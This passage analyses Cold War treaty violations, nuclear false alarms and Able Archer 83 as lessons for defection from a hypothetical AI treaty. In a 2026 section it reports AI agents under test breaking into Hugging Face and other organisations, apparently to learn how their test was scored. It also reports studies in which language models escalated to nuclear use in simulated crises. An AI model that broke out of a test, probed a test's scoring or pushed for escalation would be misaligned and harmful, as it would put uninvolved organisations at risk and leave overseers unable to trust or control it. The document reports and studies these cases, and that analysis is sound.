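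Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States announced that Russia had tested a cruise missile the treaty banned. American intelligence officials explained in 2018 how they thought Russia had disguised the tests. In their account, Russia first fired the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher, but over less than 500 kilometres. Each test looked lawful on its own, but together they allowed Russia to develop a mobile ground-launched missile with a prohibited range.

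The United States gave Russia details such as test coordinates and the names of the companies involved, but kept most of its evidence from the public to protect its sources. Russia denied everything and countered with complaints about American drones and missile-defence launchers in Romania. Ryan thought the complaint about the launchers had some merit, since the ship-based version could fire long-range cruise missiles. By early 2017, according to American officials, Russia had equipped two battalions with its new missile.

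Acton (2014), in *How to Respond to Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, warned that leaving the treaty would help Russia. He argued that the United States didn't need ground-launched missiles of its own and could cancel Russia's gain by improving its ability to detect and shoot down cruise missiles in Eastern Europe. He suggested testing radar-carrying airships there. In 2015 one of the airships broke loose in Maryland, and the army later gave up the programme.

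The Trump administration announced in February 2019 that it would withdraw from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, partly to match China, which had never been bound by the treaty and had many of the missiles it banned. Brookings' *Jettisoning arms control endangers America's edge in great power politics* objected that the administration was removing limits on potential challengers. The treaty ended that August, and about two weeks later the United States tested a cruise missile that the treaty had banned. Russia already had a head start of several years, and now it was free of the treaty while the United States took some of the blame for ending it.

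An AI developer could copy the Russian method by splitting forbidden work into permitted pieces, for example by training several models just below the cap and combining them later. An agreement would have to forbid the combination as well as the pieces, and inspectors would have to compare records from many sites.

### What made violators comply

Koch and colleagues compare the Krasnoyarsk radar with three other cases: Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty, Iraq after 1991, and North Korea's nuclear programme. Only the radar dispute ended peacefully with the violator back in compliance. They think what mattered most may have been which side was more determined. In the other cases, the violator usually cared more about keeping its weapons than the enforcers cared about removing them. Agreements with many enforcers were also harder to uphold, because Britain and France disagreed about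 Germany, and members of the UN Security Council disagreed about Iraq.

They conclude that threatening military action may be the most effective way to get an authoritarian violator to comply. But the only success was the Soviet radar, which the United States never threatened to attack. The Soviet Union was also the only one of the four violators with a large nuclear arsenal at the time. For a dispute with China over AI, patience and direct bargaining therefore have a better record than military threats. One case is weak evidence, however, and it might have ended differently without Gorbachev.

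The study's publisher, the National Institute for Public Policy, is a hawkish American institute long sceptical of arms control, and a Pentagon agency funded the research. Its authors acknowledge that they chose only cases in which someone had cheated, so the study can't show how often states comply. It does report that the Obama administration regularly certified Russian compliance with the New START treaty, which contradicts RealClearWire's claim that Moscow has cheated on every arms control agreement it ever signed.

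Their most useful advice, which doesn't depend on this outlook, is that a government should decide before signing which violations are most likely and how it would respond, and should let the other side know it has done so. When the United States signed the ABM Treaty, its officials thought an illegal radar so unlikely that they had no response ready.

### The upload hedge and the end of New START

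American and Russian missiles can carry more warheads than they normally do. The Minuteman III, for instance, was built for three but now carries one. Since the 1990s the United States has kept many of the warheads it removed so that it could put them back, or "upload" them, if Russia exceeded treaty limits.

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited deployed warheads but not those in storage. The Federation of American Scientists estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 1,900 in reserve. Crews could probably load them onto bombers within weeks and submarines within months, but land-based missiles would take much longer. Russia can also deploy stored warheads, and Acton noted in 2014 that it was developing a large missile that would make this fairly cheap.

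Uploading, or adding stored warheads to deployed missiles, can serve either as a hedge against a rival's cheating or as a way to break out of a treaty. Under New START, inspectors could visit a base at short notice and check how many warheads a missile carried. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The two governments extended the treaty for five years in 2021, but in 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to resume inspections. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation but said it would stay within the treaty's limits. The United States responded by withholding some of its own data.

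Some American analysts wanted to leave New START before it expired because of Russia's violations and China's growing arsenal. The Arms Control Association's *Life After New START* argued that withdrawing so close to that date would bring little strategic advantage. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the main limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the two governments made no formal agreement, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump called for a new and better treaty instead of an extension. Russia said it was no longer legally bound but would not exceed the limits as long as the United States didn't.

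For the first time in decades, the world's two largest nuclear arsenals have no binding limit, and both sides have plans ready to "upload", or add warheads to their existing missiles. Trachtenberg wants Congress to make uploading easier. Satellites can still count silos and submarines, but they can't see how many warheads each missile carries, so either side could begin uploading some time before the other was sure of it.

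### What depends on a second-strike force

Governments responded slowly and mildly to the Soviet radar, Biopreparat's anthrax production and Russia's cruise missile deployment. The delays did them little harm because none of these violations threatened their ability to retaliate. The United States spent six years arguing about the radar, but even if the Soviet Union had finished it, American submarines could still have destroyed Soviet cities.

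An AI agreement might not allow so much time. About six months passed between the discovery of the Krasnoyarsk radar and Reagan's first public finding that it was almost certainly a violation. If monitors found the forbidden 290-day training run from the opening example on day 90, and the government took equally long to announce its conclusion, the run would by then be finished or within a few weeks of finishing.

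Uploading is also tolerable only because extra warheads change so little. If Russia doubled its deployed force, it still could not prevent American retaliation. Reserve chips, by contrast, would shorten their owner's breakout time, so the American practice of openly keeping a large reserve could be more provocative under an AI agreement than it was under New START.

The Cold War record is most relevant if AI leaves both sides' nuclear forces safe. A violation could then damage and humiliate the victim without being fatal, and a government could spend years arguing over it, as Washington did over the radar. If AI made submarines easy to find, as American sonar did for a time, neither government could count on having that long.

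## Whether preparations for defection cause escalation

A government that might have only weeks to respond to a violation has good reason to prepare its response in advance. But a rival that discovers those preparations may think an attack is coming.

Suppose the United States wants to be able to disable Chinese data centres if China breaks an AI agreement. American planners would have to prepare while China is still complying. They would need to map the buildings, the cooling systems and the substations that supply them, and gain access, perhaps through a supplier's employee or malware in a control system. To keep the option ready, they would then have to test any malware, replace it whenever the software changes, and rehearse with the officials who would give the order.

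Chinese engineers who found American malware in their data centres wouldn't know that Washington meant to use it only if China cheated. Their government might move chips to other sites, restrict inspectors and send its own hackers into American data centres. American analysts would then see chips leaving a declared site without explanation. MIRI's draft agreement requires 14 days' notice of such a move, so a government that had been complying could break the agreement by hurrying to protect its chips.

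Secrecy within the American government could make the misunderstanding worse. Suppose analysts think there is a 10% chance that China is cheating. A cheating government would disperse its chips 80% of the time. An honest one would do so 5% of the time if nothing had alarmed it, but 40% of the time if it had just found foreign malware. If China then dispersed its chips, analysts who knew it had found the malware would raise their estimate to 18%, while analysts without clearance to know about the operation would raise theirs to 64%.

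This sequence is an inference, since no AI agreement exists to test it. Nuclear history provides evidence about some of the steps.

### War plans, early warning and false alarms

The vulnerable bombers of the 1950s gave both superpowers a reason to strike early. Robert Sprague, who served on a presidential panel on defence, recalled General Curtis LeMay telling him in 1957 that he would attack first if he saw Soviet aircraft gathering for a raid. LeMay said this was his policy, though not the country's. In 1961 the United States adopted its first war plan covering all its nuclear forces. Its preemptive option would have sent more than 3,000 weapons against about 1,000 targets in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries.

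Soviet planners reasoned similarly. According to a CIA study first published by the National Security Archive (2025), Soviet doctrine treated the first massed strike as potentially war-winning and had "a strong bias for preemption". Both superpowers therefore had plans to attack if they thought the other was about to, and each side's intelligence services were looking for signs of readiness on the other.

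The CIA study also says the Soviet Union had a doctrine of launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before it lands. The United States developed the same ability. Launch on warning protects missiles in vulnerable silos. But a missile takes only about 30 minutes to fly between the two countries, so leaders might have ten minutes or less to decide whether to fire, and a faulty sensor could start a war.

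Three false alarms show how this could have happened.

| Date | What the screens showed | Cause | Why nobody fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A large Soviet missile attack | An exercise scenario running on live American computers | Satellites and radars saw no missiles |
| 3 June 1980 | Numbers of Soviet missiles that kept changing | A faulty computer chip | The numbers made no sense, and sensors saw nothing |
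| 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles | Sunlight reflected off clouds into a Soviet satellite's sensors | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that an attack would be so small |

Even so, American forces reacted to the first two alarms. In 1979 fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him aboard. In 1980 bomber crews started their engines. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev called the 1979 alarm "fraught with a tremendous danger" in a message to President Carter.

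In each case people had a reason to doubt the machine, and doubting it would have been harder in a crisis. Suppose a warning is 1,000 times as likely to appear during a real attack as at any other time. If officials think the chance of an attack is one in a million, the warning raises it to only 0.1%. If they start at one in a hundred, the same warning raises it to 91%. Preparations for a rival's defection could therefore be dangerous even if they never cause a false alarm, because they make the rival's officials more likely to believe one.

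### Able Archer 83

Six weeks after Petrov's false alarm, NATO rehearsed its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, held from 2 to 11 November 1983. The Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner in September, and American Pershing II missiles, which could reach Soviet territory within minutes, were about to arrive in West Germany. The KGB was running an operation called RYaN to look for signs of a Western first strike.

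The National Security Archive (2013) counted at least four features of the exercise that earlier "routine" versions lacked. According to a British report from March 1984, NATO had substantially changed its message formats and procedures for moving to nuclear war. In messages sent before the exercise, forces also moved, on paper, from normal readiness to general alert, whereas earlier exercises had begun at general alert.

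American signals intelligence found that the Soviet 4th Air Army had gone on alert, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe, advised against raising the American alert level in response. In a memo he wrote as he retired in January 1989, he asked what might have happened if the United States had begun readying its own forces as a precaution. He also doubted the usual assurance that Western intelligence would have noticed a real Soviet alert.

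Perroots's memo led to an investigation by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviewed secret files and held more than 75 interviews. The board concluded in 1990 that the United States might unintentionally have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". It believed Soviet leaders were genuinely worried, and that at least some of their forces were preparing to preempt or counterattack a NATO strike. It praised Perroots for not escalating.

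Others think the danger was much smaller. A CIA assessment in 1984 found that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. Nate Jones, who has written a book on the exercise, disputes that conclusion using documents declassified since. The historian Simon Miles, drawing on the archives of former Warsaw Pact countries, argued in 2020 that RYaN was nowhere near operational in 1983 and that Pact observers watched the exercise calmly. One critic quoted by the National Security Archive (2015) called the literature on the war scare "an echo chamber of inadequate research and misguided analysis".

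The CIA study of Soviet doctrine said that nobody knew how far the war scare reflected real fear and how far Soviet officials had used it for their own purposes. The public record also shrank in 2025, when the State Department removed 15 pages on Able Archer, including Perroots's memo, from its official history after the CIA won a court case over the original document.

The Soviet alert is fairly well documented, but it isn't evidence that Soviet leaders came close to ordering an attack. Forces that fear an attack may prepare to retaliate, and from outside this can look the same as preparing to strike first. Miles may well be right about the mood in Moscow, but American officers didn't have his archives in November 1983, and Perroots worried about how they might respond to the Soviet alert. Two senior CIA officials who answered his memo accepted part of this, writing that another officer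 in his position, without better warning from Washington, might have recommended a precautionary alert that "could have serious escalatory consequences".

The advisory board also criticised American analysts for assuming that Soviet leaders knew, as Americans did, that the United States wasn't going to start a war. Analysts who judge how China would see American preparations could easily make the same mistake.

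### Why spying can look like sabotage

Spying on a rival's training run and sabotaging it both require an intruder to get into the rival's network, steal passwords, learn how the machines are connected and avoid discovery for months. An intruder who can read a model's files can often change or delete them too, and may need only a few more commands. The defender usually finds the intrusion before the intruder has given those commands.

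Ben Buchanan argued in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that states break into each other's networks partly for defensive reasons, such as learning about threats in advance, but that the target has good reason to fear the worst. The systems an intruder enters can give some clue to its purpose. In 2024, American agencies concluded that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon was preparing for sabotage, partly because it had entered water and power systems that held few secrets worth stealing. China denied involvement.

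That clue would be much weaker in an AI data centre, where an intruder could have reason to steal, sabotage or do both. CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a report on a cyber exercise, shows how closely theft and sabotage overlap. In the exercise, an AI agent playing China disrupted contractors that supply the American military, then began corrupting the information that people and software relied on for decisions, including training data. CSIS's precedent for the disruption was an espionage campaign in which Chinese hackers had tried to enter technology suppliers with stolen passwords.

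An AI agreement could make such intrusions more common, because each side would want to check on the other. MAIM relies on them even more, since states without a treaty would have to spy to learn whether a rival had crossed a red line. A government might tolerate foreign hackers in its data centres in a calm period, but if it found them a week before an important training run ended, it might assume they were there to sabotage the run.

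### Intrusions that nobody ordered

In 2026 it also became realistic to explain an intrusion as the act of an AI agent that no person had told to break in. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity test had taken part. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

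Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said in September that its agents had also probed US government websites.

These incidents involved American companies, and no foreign government is known to have mistaken them for an attack by the United States. The effect of a similar incident in a treaty crisis can therefore only be inferred. Suppose AI agents from a Chinese company entered an American power supplier's network while the United States suspected China of secret training. The Chinese government might have ordered the intrusion, the company might have acted alone, the agents might have strayed from a test, or a third country might have stolen the model and used it. All four could leave similar traces on the supplier's machines.

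The best evidence would be the agents' instructions and messages, which the suspect would hold. OpenAI needed about a week to identify its own agents, and METR learned what they were trying to do by examining their reasoning and messages. An American government would have to ask China for the same records, which might reveal how a Chinese company's best model worked. A government that wanted to sabotage a rival could also order an attack and claim that its agents had escaped, so China might not be believed even if its explanation were honest.

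*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, in which people playing senior American officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND ran the exercise four times, all before the real incidents. Running it again with Chinese players, or with a treaty deadline approaching, would help show how people judge intent when they have reason to suspect a rival.

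### What simulated crises can show

Researchers have also tested AI models in simulated nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play in pairs as the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

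On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. They then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They could choose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to full nuclear war. Random accidents sometimes made a nuclear-level action more extreme than the model had intended, and the opponent couldn't tell that it was an accident. At least one such accident happened in 86% of the games.

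At least one model used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, all except the one GPT-5.2 played against itself. The table shows how often each model reached each of three levels of escalation in the games it played.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of all-out nuclear attack | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
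| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2 the other two times. After one model took a nuclear-level action, including a threat, its opponent backed down only 25% of the time. No model made a concession, even when losing.

The game's rules explain part of this. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. Some models escaped defeat with a nuclear strike on the last turn, whereas a real leader who tried this would expect to lose cities in return. Some scenarios also included a warning that the model's opportunity might not come again. Models given this warning cited it as a reason to act early, which is weak evidence that they would have thought of it themselves.

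Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding. The results also can't show how often human leaders would use nuclear weapons. Human leaders have avoided using them since 1945, through several severe crises, and they worry about their families, their voters and their own safety. The games are better evidence about what might happen if officials relied on AI for advice. The effect of deadlines is particularly worrying, because GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all of its games with a deadline and 17% of those without one. A state that expected a rival to finish a training run by a certain date would also face a deadline.

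No exact replication is known, but two later studies suggest that the results depend heavily on the set-up. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios with real countries in the leading role. It asked every version of each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In crises the models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers, but threatened to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

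The two studies disagree less than these figures suggest. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions by the two players combined. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include nuclear use. A chance of about 9% per decision would produce Payne's 95%. The gap between 2% and 9% could come from the rules, the models or the pressure that builds up during a game.

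Jensen and colleagues also found that all five answers to the same crisis question agreed only 43% of the time. On arms control, which is closer to the subject of defection, GLM and Gemini refused to cooperate with an agreement in about 70% of their answers, while ERNIE and GPT cooperated in more than half of theirs. In a small follow-up test that let models reject the choices, they did so in 14 of 24 answers on arms control and proposed cooperation with conditions in all 14. The study has no human answers for comparison.

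The second study, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), asked nine models for a single decision in a game where a nuclear strike guaranteed victory and the opponent couldn't retaliate. Five models launched in most or nearly all cases. When it was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 40% of the time in English but never in Japanese. An official would therefore learn very little from asking a model once, whether the answer was reassuring or alarming.

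*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, in which people play governments and AI companies. Players often stole each other's models or algorithms. Races often divided them into national blocs, and the losing bloc used military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Players commonly deceived each other even after agreeing to slow down. Over the years, the organisers became more worried about war and came to think that a good outcome often required each government to guarantee the other's autonomy.

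This is the closest evidence from human players on defection from an AI agreement, but it consists of the recollections of three organisers, and nobody counted how often each outcome occurred. One of the game's aims is to raise awareness of catastrophic AI risk, which may affect how people play it.

RAND has run more structured exercises. Girven reports 52 sessions using nine scenarios, and says they are meant to prepare officials rather than predict events. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions in which players learned that China had begun a $200 billion project to reach AGI within 12 months. Players who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough to require bypassing the normal government procedures that would give someone like Perroots a chance to object.

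### Ways to slow a crisis down

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev could take many hours to arrive, so Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963. A hotline lets a government explain itself quickly only if the other side answers. After an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, American officials had trouble reaching anyone in Beijing for hours. In 2023 China's defence minister refused a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 would need regular tests and staff with the authority to answer at any hour.

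Advance notice can prevent some alarms. A CIA-linked memo from March 1984 shows that some American officials already thought it wise to warn Moscow of future nuclear exercises, and in 1989 the two countries agreed to give notice of one large bomber exercise a year. But the notice has to reach the right people. In 1995 Norway told Russia about a research rocket weeks before launching it, but the message never reached the radar operators, and President Yeltsin opened his nuclear briefcase.

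Governments could require AI companies to report within a day that their agents had left a test environment, and to preserve the agents' records for experts from both countries. An honest report would be most convincing if it arrived before the victim noticed the intrusion. Companies might delay for fear of lawsuits or embarrassment, so governments would probably have to protect those that reported promptly and punish those that didn't.

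Keeping AI data centres apart from nuclear command would reduce the worst danger, which is that an attack on a forbidden training run could look like the start of a nuclear war. This could happen if the training run shared a building with computers that processed missile warnings. James Acton warned in 2018 about a similar problem with satellites that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but those promises don't cover where the computers should be. Separation also makes attacking a data centre seem safer, because the data centre clearly has no nuclear role.

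The parties could also write graduated responses, of the kind Daley recommends, into the treaty. For example, it could let each side demand an inspection after an unexplained chip movement and suspend chip sales if the other refused. Each side would expect these steps from the other, so they would be less likely to look like the start of a war. But these steps would do little to stop a cheating party that expected to finish a dangerous system first.

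Governments could also choose slower options. Spare chips and a plan to resume training would still be useful after a week's delay, whereas a rival might find hidden malware in that time. Mazarr admits that his own plan's pledges not to attack would do little by themselves while the two countries trust each other so little. Slower options fail if the rival could gain a decisive advantage during the delay.

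### Whether visible readiness prevents cheating

All of these remedies could make a government look less ready to respond, and a rival might then decide to cheat. Iklé's argument that detection alone would not deter a violator is the main reason to prepare. Payne's games seem to support his argument. GPT-5.2 showed restraint in the games without a deadline, and opponents that had learned to trust this took advantage. It won none of those games against other models, even though it had more nuclear weapons on average. But the game's rules reward whoever escalates further, so restraint was bound to be a disadvantage. When Claude played itself, each side treated the other's threats as credible, and the game still reached nuclear use by the fourth turn.

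The CIA study says the Pershing II missiles gave the Soviet Union another reason to strike first if it thought NATO was about to use nuclear weapons. The missiles also gave the United States something to trade, and the 1987 INF Treaty eliminated them along with the Soviet missiles that had prompted their deployment. Supporters of visible readiness can fairly cite the treaty, but they should also consider the years of greater danger before it and Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985, which nobody could have planned on. Colin Powell, then a military assistant at the Pentagon, described the dilemma in a memo about a 1984 nuclear exercise, writing that the exercise could show "strength of purpose" or suggest that the United States intended to use nuclear weapons.

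Whether visible preparations are worthwhile depends on how bad cheating would be compared with an accidental nuclear war. Suppose they cut the yearly chance of cheating from 10% to 5%, but raise the yearly chance of such a war from 0.1% to 0.5%. They are then worthwhile only if the war would be less than 12.5 times as bad as the cheating. Someone who thinks a secret training run would bring a modest military advantage should reject them, because a nuclear war would be far worse, but someone who thinks the run would probably end in human extinction should accept them. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and they would differ from one preparation to another.

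Sabotage plans are probably the kind of preparation most likely to cause escalation. A threat deters only if the rival knows about it, but a government has to keep its malware secret or the rival will remove it. The malware does little to discourage cheating before the rival discovers it and can cause great alarm afterwards. Spare chips, monitoring equipment and plans for resuming training remain useful even if a government shows them to inspectors. Spare chips can also cause alarm, but the rival can count them and will usually have time to ask what they are for.
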